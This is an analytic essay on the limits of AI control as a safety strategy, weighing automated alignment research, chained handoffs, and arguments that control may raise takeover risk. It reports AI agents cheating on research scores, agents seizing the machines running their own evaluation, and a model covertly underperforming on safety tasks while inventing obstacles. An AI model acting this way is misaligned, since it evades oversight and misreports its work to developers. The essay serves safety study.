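Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. That is roughly four times control's share of technical safety researchers, as estimated in the essay arguing for eight alignment researchers to each control researcher.

His main reason is that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems "robustly good", meaning that it helps under many different assumptions about what comes later. He considers this common sense, and feels that sceptics have some duty to explain why a scheming early AI wouldn't be a problem. He hasn't made a detailed estimate to justify the importance of control, because that would require forecasting how AI development will go. For example, an escaped AI might push developers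 into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have held back, which is another way a failure at the first stage could raise the risk at the second.

Shlegeris also pointed out that control is meant to cover sabotaged research as well as sudden catastrophes. In the sabotage example, covering sabotaged research makes the difference between 56% and 66%. He does not count getting good research out of AIs that aren't scheming as part of control. He favours work on that too, but thinks it needs somewhat different methods. His reply therefore addresses Wentworth's objection for research that a hostile AI spoils, but not for research that an honest AI gets wrong.

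The two also disagreed about a small example. Shlegeris thought that checking an AI's answers for consistency would make it hard for even a brilliant AI to lie about a numerical question. Wentworth replied that an AI can be consistently wrong without making anything up. If most human experts are mistaken, and training has rewarded the AI for agreeing with experts, it may give their answer every time, even if it in some sense knows better. He claimed only that a simple consistency check wouldn't solve this problem, not that the problem was very hard to solve.

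Other commenters thought Wentworth had overstated what the first stage requires. One argued that early AIs only need to help build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, which is notably easier than aligning a superintelligence. Another was hopeful about AIs that are short of superintelligence but capable and trustworthy enough to replace all the humans working on safety. Either goal lowers the standard that the first generation's research has to meet, but the later stages remain, because those successors would still have to solve the problem of superintelligence themselves.

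Another commenter asked why Wentworth had singled out control, since three of his variants are failures of leadership or organisation and the rest could ruin any kind of safety research. Wentworth answered that good technical understanding helps organisations too. In a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, company leaders can use the knowledge, officials can base regulations on it, and average researchers can work without fooling themselves. He agreed that several other kinds of safety research had the same weakness to some extent.

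### The disagreement they never argued out

Eight months later, Wentworth explained in the comments why he had not answered Shlegeris. He felt that Shlegeris's reply had mostly accepted the limitations and repeated that scheming seemed important, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's central belief. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that they had identified this disagreement but had not debated it.

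Wentworth sketched his reasons elsewhere in the discussion. Someone had said that his position seemed to require not caring whether huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming against their developers. He replied that he thought this picture was probably wrong, and that any of several things could make it so. The AIs that matter most may arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs at von Neumann's level. Simple monitoring, such as reading an AI's written reasoning, may still work well enough at that level. The AIs may not scheme by default, or their schemes may fail because they don't fully cooperate with each other. Or the future may be so strange that intuitions about a society of such schemers don't apply.

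The argument about monitoring looks weaker now that OpenAI says it can rely less and less on its models' written reasoning. The argument that AIs may not scheme by default has held up better so far. By April 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents had found misbehaviour but no scheming. Greenblatt's experience also fits Wentworth's view that slop is a bigger obstacle than scheming at present levels of both. None of this evidence comes from AIs as capable as the ones the two men disagree about.

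Slop and scheming may also be harder to separate than Wentworth's argument requires. Greenblatt thinks the AIs he used had learned to seek the appearance of success, probably because training rewarded it. He describes two ways this could become more dangerous. An AI might pursue apparent success more broadly and over longer periods, tamper with the evidence people use to judge it, and eventually take over. Or companies might keep choosing training methods that produce models that behave well in use but still game their training. Scheming AIs fit that description. If he is right about either route, slop could be an early symptom of the problem that control is meant to contain.

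### Which stage Christiano's warning concerns

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train modern chatbots. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September but was speaking for himself.

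Paul Christiano has no mathematical model behind his warning and calls any number a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes for much better odds because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives his September estimates of 4% within a year and 15% within three. By mid-November, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%.

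The three-year figure mostly concerns the transition to superintelligence, not early AI. Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI will take over more and more of AI research and speed it up until people can no longer control the systems they are producing. He told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In Wentworth's model, most of this risk belongs to p₂, although it is now much closer in time.

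The coin flip gives a rough idea of how large p₂ might be on the fastest path. If p₁ is 10% and the overall chance of survival is 50%, p₂ is about 44%, far below the commenter's 99%. Halving p₁ would then raise the chance of survival to 53%, and halving p₂ would raise it to 70%.

Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He also hopes that AIs will find the answer while AI research is accelerating, which Wentworth thinks will fail because of slop. People may be in a poor position to check that answer. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so that they have to rely on AI to review other AI.

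Christiano's account of why an AI would take over is closer to Greenblatt's than to Wentworth's. In his view, training produces AIs that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI was testing ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks humanity might find it hard to recover if a far more capable model did something similar. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) suggests some milder endings, such as the AI getting its reward and wanting nothing more, or deciding that the attempt was too risky.

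Control could help against an AI that cheats for a high score even if the AI isn't scheming, because restrictions on what an AI can do don't depend on its motives. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were far weaker than a superintelligence. Christiano's warning therefore gives developers a reason to use control on their current models, though it also supports Wentworth's view that most of the danger comes from stronger AI.

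## Whether safety work done below the limit holds above it

Proponents of AI control accept that it will eventually stop working, so much of its value depends on what people do with the AIs it makes usable. Proponents hope these AIs will help make much stronger ones safe. But the safety research has to apply to systems that don't exist yet, and developers can't safely learn by letting those systems fail.

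Someone also has to decide when to stop relying on control, a point researchers call the handoff. After it, safety rests on AIs that people have judged trustworthy, rather than on measures that would work even if the AIs were hostile. If that judgement is wrong, there may be no safeguard left to catch the mistake.

### Ways out of the control period

In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, his 2024 dialogue with Habryka, Greenblatt listed four ways in which early AIs could help people get past the period when safety depends on control:

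- They could help to make the early transformatively useful AIs seriously aligned, to the point where people could hand them full power over the world.
- They could develop methods for controlling or aligning more powerful AIs. The hardest version of this is alignment that works at any level of capability.
- They could provide most of what people wanted from powerful AI, such as great wealth, and give their owners and governments a big enough advantage to stop anyone building stronger AI for a long time.
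- They could speed up alternatives to AI, such as emulating human brains on computers or enhancing human intelligence biologically. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to do quickly without extremely capable AI.

Giving the early AIs full power would be a complete handoff, but preventing stronger AI might not require one. Greenblatt suspected that alignment without any limit would be very hard, but that weaker results could be enough. He admitted that every option leaves part of the problem to later AIs, which would have to solve alignment problems of their own.

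Habryka first objected that nobody has a concrete plan for using mildly superhuman AIs, and that people will struggle to make real progress on alignment with them. He was especially wary of the idea that developers can build the AIs first and work out what to do with them later, which was roughly how he read OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan.

Greenblatt had just made a similar argument, that if people today could do something useful about the period after control, a far more capable AI workforce could do it later, so present-day researchers will find it hard to compete. Habryka answered that this was perhaps the part of the control approach that frightened him most. He thinks plans to get smarter first and decide later are opaque, and he expects people to make a lot of mistakes with them.

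Greenblatt mostly agreed about the lack of a plan. He said that developers should have one and test it by starting on the work in advance, and that it would be embarrassing if they didn't. His argument about the later workforce also has a gap, because more research from more capable AIs is an advantage only if someone can tell which of it is right.

Habryka also expected AI to change a great deal as it improves. It might start learning continuously during use, or someone might find a way to apply a billion times more computing power to a single task. He argued that such changes make it hard to predict whether control would work, and Greenblatt called this a serious concern. The same changes could break an alignment method that early AIs had developed and tested on systems like themselves.

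### Why a trustworthy researcher is an easier target

The main reason for optimism is that the first generation of AIs doesn't have to solve the whole problem. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes a nearer goal, an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could build the superintelligence could also build the AI researcher. It may be easier, since humans might manage to build the AI researcher but need its help to build the superintelligence.

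Aligning a human-level AI researcher is probably easier than aligning a superintelligence. Developers can compare a human-level researcher with human experts whose work they already know. A superintelligence would be better at misleading them during tests and at finding strategies they had never considered. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think the field is ready to align AI that is smarter than people. But he calls it a "much easier" challenge to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026).

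"As trustworthy as a human" is a higher standard than it sounds, however. Each copy of an AI must be considerably more reliable than a typical researcher if a workforce of copies is to be as reliable as a human research field. Societies cope with untrustworthy individuals partly because people differ, so when one person is dishonest or mistaken, someone else can often object. But thousands of copies of one AI may all share the same flaw.

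Carlsmith separates this goal from the handoff, which in research means that humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the work's safety or quality. An AI could do expert research while people still checked it. The checking wouldn't necessarily slow the AI down, since it could keep working while people read its results and stepped in only when they found a problem. This is safe as long as people can recognise problems in the results.

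He also allows for the possibility that no amount of research at the top human level would be enough. In that case, he thinks people should either not build superintelligence or try to enhance human researchers instead.

### A chain of safety assessments

At the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, ask what could go wrong with this kind of plan even if no AI is sabotaging the research. They describe AI development as a series of agents. Developers first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Agent 0 and human researchers then study how to align Agent 1 and produce a safety assessment, an overall judgement based on many pieces of evidence. Its main output is an estimate of

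P(Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence)

If the estimate is good enough, the developers start using Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. People do less of the work at each stage of this bootstrapping. Each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research, because the next assessment will depend on that research.

Because the chain has to start from an agent that isn't scheming, control can only postpone the moment when somebody has to establish that.

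Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibilities that Agent 0 is scheming and that the research fails to find a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developers would at least know that they had failed. The paper focuses on a third outcome, in which the research looks convincing and the assessment reports a low risk, but both are wrong. Wentworth predicts much the same thing in his argument about slop, but Bowkis and colleagues say more about where the errors would come from.

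The researchers first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, like proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task doesn't, though it may still be easy to judge. For example, people can reliably see whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it show one. The researchers call a fuzzy task "hard-to-supervise" if human judgement of it is systematically flawed, and these are the tasks that cause trouble.

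Developers can't measure whether a very capable AI would behave well with real power, because they can't safely give it that power and watch. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Somebody also has to combine this evidence into one estimate and decide which lines of alignment research deserve more effort.

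Human judgement in science has often been poor. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence. They corrected the mistake because experiments eventually exposed it. Researchers correct their mistakes less well in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology. In alignment, the decisive experiment may be the release of a misaligned AI, which would come too late for researchers to learn from it.

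### When the evidence shares an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, they may all be wrong together. Someone who treats them as independent will conclude that the risk is low, and that assessment can be badly overconfident even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

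Some arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose that five checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that they share an assumption with a 5% chance of being wrong, and that none of them would detect the danger if it is. Then

P(all five miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 5%

This is about 5,000 times the original figure. More checks of the same kind, even 50, would leave it at 5%. Replacing one of the five with a check that doesn't need the assumption would reduce it to about 0.5%.

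Suppose a developer put the chance of scheming at 25% beforehand, and a safe AI always passes. Passing five independent checks lowers that estimate to about one in 300,000, but only to about 1.6% if the checks share the assumption.

These numbers are invented, and in practice developers wouldn't know how likely a shared assumption was to be wrong, or even that they were making it. AIs trained on the same data might share a bias, and so might the people who review their work. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. For instance, many results might depend on the next agent being unable to manipulate its own training, and if it learned to, they would all fail at once.

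One response is to rely on fewer studies, which makes the dependence between them easier to follow. But if an AI chooses the important studies, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues think forecasting and engineering may have useful methods, such as diagrams of how the pieces of evidence in a safety case depend on each other.

### Ten handoffs in a row

Small risks of failure at each handoff from one agent to the next can add up to a considerable risk overall. Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes ten handoffs, and each has a 95% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 90% overall, each handoff would need about a 99% chance.

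Twenty handoffs are safer than ten only if each carries less than half the risk of each of the ten. That is plausible if most of the danger comes from the size of the capability gap at each handoff, but not if it comes from a mistake that people could make at any of them.

The calculation treats every failure as permanent. A failure might be permanent, since a misaligned agent would help assess its own successor. But if people discovered the problem in time, they could return to the last agent they had good reason to trust.

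It also assumes that each step has its own independent 95% chance of success. If a single fact decides whether all the handoffs succeed, such as whether one alignment method works at every level of capability, and that fact has a 95% chance of being favourable, then the whole chain has a 95% chance of succeeding. A shared assumption can therefore make a chain of steps more likely to succeed, even though it makes a set of checks much weaker. But if the assumption is false, the chain fails however careful the work at each step is.

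### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will probably be worse with AI. Like Wentworth, they worry about training that rewards human approval. The mistakes that survive this training are concentrated where human review is weakest, and more training may make them harder to find.

AIs may also make mistakes that no person would. The researchers imagine an AI giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who looks at the file name can easily fix this. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so the same information could leak in ways that a reviewer wouldn't think to check.

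The amount of research adds to the difficulty, since hurried reviewers catch less. A safety assessment that draws on thousands of studies also has more hidden connections than one that draws on ten. Later, AIs may invent the measures of alignment as well as try to improve on them, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that used it. Some solutions for superintelligence might eventually depend on concepts that people can't follow.

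Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AIs for work that people can't judge well, and neither is ready. One is to train on similar tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn their faults. People also can't directly measure how well the skill has carried over, because they can't reliably judge the AI's work on the harder tasks.

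The other way is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise AI on work beyond their ability, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Some of the easier questions will still need judgement, such as how much can be learned about the next agent from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another.

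### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith proposed an answer to much of this in an essay published a year before the UK paper. He suggests starting with alignment research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks much of alignment research is like ordinary science, which humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating. What he calls conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because people have little to go on except thinking about it. He wants to automate the checkable research first, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to make the conceptual research safer to automate.

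For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how training carries over to new tasks, or on which kinds of AI assistance help people find hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues identify these two open problems, which hinder automating the rest of the research, and experiments might help solve them. They propose some experiments of this kind, including one that would give non-experts a question that specialists can judge and see which methods bring the non-experts closest to the right answer.

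Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right, so checking every line matters less. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, although experiments could help there too.

He is somewhat reassured that companies will need to solve similar evaluation problems to automate other kinds of science, including research that makes AI more capable. Until they do, that research will be harder to automate too. But mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and the solutions may arrive too late if AI is already improving very quickly. He also worries about lack of data, effort and time, and says he has no fancy answers to those problems.

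How much of this works depends on how much judgement the checkable research needs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even in an apparently routine task, such as looking for bad behaviour in a model, an AI has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. Omissions are another difficulty, because a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI reports in a safety argument but has much less to check when the AI reports no gaps.

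### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The best evidence for starting with measurable problems comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

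Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw how it scored on three to five tests. They could also read one another's results. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

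For instance, raising a model from 60% to 80% achieves half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the test results by taking their geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents had only one test to improve, the result didn't carry over, as one would expect from the arithmetic of shared assumptions.

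The agents also did better than human experts, in a limited sense. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't match, rather than as a direct comparison. The AI cost about $4 an hour, while the humans were paid $150.

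A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, they tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

A smaller experiment more closely resembles one link in the chain of agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72%.

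So a weaker AI can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when it has a good metric to optimize. But the gap between the two models was small: the weaker scored 156 on an index of general capability and the stronger scored 158. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, which a developer would do next to make the model more capable.

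Claude models also did much of the checking. In the main experiments, one monitored the agents' code, and another ran the conversation audits and judged the results. A blind spot shared by these models could affect several stages at once. The researchers also used other kinds of tests, including some scored by fixed rules.

The study's tests worked because people know what sycophancy or deception looks like in a small model. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers would have no test to aim for if a failure appeared only in much stronger AI. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) welcomes the automation of problems with a clear score but says others are harder to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Developers would need to answer that question before relying on the technique beyond control's limit.

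### Judging research without a score

Without a clear score, people have to rely on judgement, and AI has so far judged safety research poorly in tests. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The final test used 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

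The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for other human researchers was 77%. Chance could explain the scores of nearly all the other models, which were close to 50%. The margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, and with nearly 20 models tested, a top score of 60% would not be very surprising even if all were guessing. But Fable 5 scored only 48% with little reasoning and 60% with a lot, which suggests that its result wasn't just luck.

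Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to the quality of the research. Changing the order of the two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Failures like these may be fairly easy to fix.

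Strong general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about research. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. The lowest score was about 41%, but a model that guesses on 92 pairs will sometimes score that low, so the result doesn't show a preference for bad research.

Before discussing the proposals with a partner, the human researchers agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise the overall rate. Agreement reached 68% among those who felt strongly confident afterwards, and 77% only when the test was narrowed to the clearest cases. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal, so they might have agreed more with more time. Even so, if experts often disagree about which safety research is worth doing,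 a developer can't easily train an AI on their approval or use that approval to decide when a handoff is safe.

Agreeing with the experts also doesn't make a model right. A model could score 100% by copying their opinions, including their mistakes, and a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them. TASTE is therefore a reasonable test of whether AI can stand in for today's safety researchers, but it can't show whether the AI or the researchers would recognise research that will still work for a superintelligence.

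Studies in other fields point to a similar weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) reports a test in which agents were given the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars to spend and six days. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them because of poor data, and when their own reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them.

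*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers far more, with over 90,000 research proposals from six models. It compares proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models usually found the right general directions but rarely the specific approaches researchers later used. Expert reviewers who didn't know which work came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human work on chance of success.

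Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite broader analyses which found that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and has passed an expert baseline. The weakness in choosing questions may therefore not last, at least where researchers can check the results. Carlsmith's plan could still work while humans choose the questions and AI does most of the rest, but research would then move only as fast as those humans could choose good questions.

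Another result, from November 2026, is harder to classify as either slop or scheming. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks when it believed they were for safety research, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On otherwise matched tasks, it completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list when the task description mentioned safety and 16% when it mentioned AI capabilities. In real work, it had abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Its written reasoning usually showed no decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

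OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious and avoided refusing openly. Telling it to be careful made the gap between its safety work and its other work 50% larger. Whatever the cause, the model did about three-eighths less of the work when the aim was safety, so a company that used it for both kinds of research would have made slower progress on safety without knowing why. OpenAI could measure the difference because it had tasks with a hidden marking list, but nobody knows what should be on such a list for research on how to align a superintelligence.

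## Whether a limited safeguard makes the eventual failure worse

If the safety research done under AI control turns out to be wrong or takes too long, developers may reach the capability limit with nothing to replace control. An AI that escapes at that point will be more capable than one that would have escaped earlier without control. Some critics conclude that using control could leave people worse off than not using it.

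### The doomed climber

The most general version of this argument comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI safety* (Philosophical Studies, 2025). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so the onlooker should withhold the chalk.

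Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (The philosophers count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which we should expect the first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

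It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument allows for luck, because the second and third premises are about expected outcomes. The climber might land on pillows from high up or on spikes from lower down, but a higher fall is still worse on average.

Cappelen and colleagues do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking front doors, since neither makes later instruments or burglars more dangerous. They present the AI case as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to choose a premise to give up.

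### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists deny that failure is certain. The philosophers reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a later disaster would involve more powerful AI. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. The arithmetic behind Shear's objection has much the same condition.

They see three obstacles to this. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Second, near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. Similarly, a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard may be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board. Third, if AI strengthens both attack and defence, the balance between them will fluctuate. Attack will then sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

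Mitigation means accepting that a failure will come and trying to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. The philosophers think the same obstacles apply, and that nobody can undo some damage, such as deaths. Mitigation might also make the timing of the failure more variable, which matters if damage rises steeply with power. Suppose damage is the square of the AI's power. A failure at power 10 does 100 units of damage, but if failure is equally likely at power 5 or 15, the average damage is 125 units. The philosophers make an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which the climber could also grab on her way down. Those might be worth having even if she climbed higher because of them.

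The third reply, holism, is that it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. In one version, people learn from a serious failure how to prevent others. The philosophers answer that if giving the climber chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They admit they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks a bad fall would end all climbing forever and a mild one wouldn't. In another version, the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, but the philosophers consider this too speculative to rely on.

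The last version of holism starts with a case in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, provided the later attacks are certain and nothing you do affects them. With AI, it isn't clear that either condition holds. The decision is harder if the destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its security.

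### Where the argument applies to control

The third premise is plausible for control. If control works at all, it prevents some failures of early AI, so the first failure will probably come later and involve a stronger AI.

The first premise conflicts with the plan of control's proponents, who want a handoff, or a halt to development, before control fails. In the climbing analogy, the climber would use the chalk to reach a ledge and stay there. One reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that they had overlooked halting, which the reader considered the central safety measure people are arguing for. Another reader conceded that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods.

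A handoff or halt doesn't have to be certain to answer the argument. Let L₁ be the loss from an early failure without control, L₂ the loss from a later failure with it, and h the chance that control leads to a successful handoff or halt first. If the early failure would otherwise be certain, control reduces the expected loss when

(1 − h) × L₂ < L₁, or h > 1 − L₁/L₂

If the later failure would be ten times as bad, h has to be above 90%. If it would be twice as bad, 50% is the threshold. If the early failure would already be as bad as a failure can get, any chance of a handoff or halt is enough. (Developers who would halt without using control at all could avoid both losses.)

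Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that once a fall is fatal, extra height doesn't make it worse. If there is a maximum level of damage, the argument therefore applies only up to a height that might be fatal. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, because an AI could do worse than kill everyone, for instance by torturing people forever.

For someone who considers permanent takeover the worst possible outcome, the argument is weaker inside the control window, where an uncontrolled AI could already take over. Suppose an uncontrolled AI near the start of the window has a 40% chance of taking over, and a failure of control at the end would certainly lead to takeover. Control then needs a 60% chance of ending in a handoff or halt to avoid raising the risk of takeover. If the uncontrolled AI's chance were 90%, control would need only a 10% chance. The argument is strongest against using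 control on weaker AIs, whose failures people would survive and might learn from.

### Kulveit's missing warning shots

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raises this concern in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), though he calls his argument mostly a guess about how things will play out. He expects control to make little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is going badly, he thinks control may prevent moderately large warning shots but increase the chance of complete takeovers and of warnings too weak to change anything.

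Kulveit argues that the world already resists takeover by any single agent; overthrowing the Chinese government, for instance, isn't easy. In most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, he thinks the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, after a public accident. A company that caught the AI privately would have strong reasons to play the incident down. He predicted vague statements such as "our safety systems performed as designed, preventing bad things".

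He compares control to a dam that can hold back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but not a 50-year flood. People feel safe and build houses closer to the river, so the big flood does more damage. He also cites aviation, where people in the field already knew about problems but governments acted on them only after people died.

Greenblatt replied that this was a real concern but that he doubted it made control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misbehaviour were to avoid looking for it. Most of what he expects a scheming AI to do, such as sabotaging work inside the company, would cause no visible accident outside, so if the company doesn't catch it, nobody will. He thinks waiting could produce a much stronger response only in the case of an escape, which might also go unnoticed.

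A simple comparison shows what they disagree about. Take an attempt that control could stop. If nobody stops it, let t be the chance that it leads to takeover, and a the later risk if it ends in a public accident instead. If control does stop it, let c be the later risk. Letting the attempt go ahead gives a better chance of survival only if

(1 − t)(1 − a) > 1 − c

Suppose the later risk is 20% after a public accident and 30% after the company catches an attempt and plays it down. The accident then gives a better chance of survival if t is below 12.5%. If the company instead reports the catch so convincingly that the later risk falls to 21%, the accident is better only if t is below 1.25%. If nobody would have noticed the attempt, letting it go ahead gains nothing. The formula also omits the harm to the accident's victims.

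Greenblatt could imagine a case that supports Kulveit's side, in which a weak AI might escape with almost no hope of taking power but do enough obvious damage to alarm people far more than catching it would. He thought this unlikely, because he doesn't expect AIs to escape and do much visible damage until they have a plausible chance of success. Kulveit expects a fairly smooth range of incidents, from small accidents to catastrophes, and would prefer less capable AIs to cause the early ones. He also doubts that a company would shut down a new model just because it caught the model misbehaving.

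Kulveit's example was Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney's strange conversations alarmed people outside the AI companies, and some users wanted to "free" it. Kulveit guessed that proper control measures would have prevented all of this. Greenblatt answered that almost any serious effort to manage the chatbot's behaviour would have done so. He didn't expect similar incidents in future, and doubted that Sydney had much effect on society's response. Sydney shows that odd AI behaviour can reach the public, but it is weak evidence that a public scare changes what companies or governments do.

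Another commenter thought it seemed "naïvely evil" to let the world walk knowingly into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit said he wasn't advocating that anyone create warning shots. The commenter replied that Kulveit was still advocating not preventing them, because of mistakes he expected other people to make. In the dam analogy, that would mean leaving today's houses unprotected in case people later built more. Based on the formula, a less drastic remedy would be to make companies report what they catch, which would bring c closer to a without anyone having to suffer the accident.

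### Whether control brings superintelligence closer

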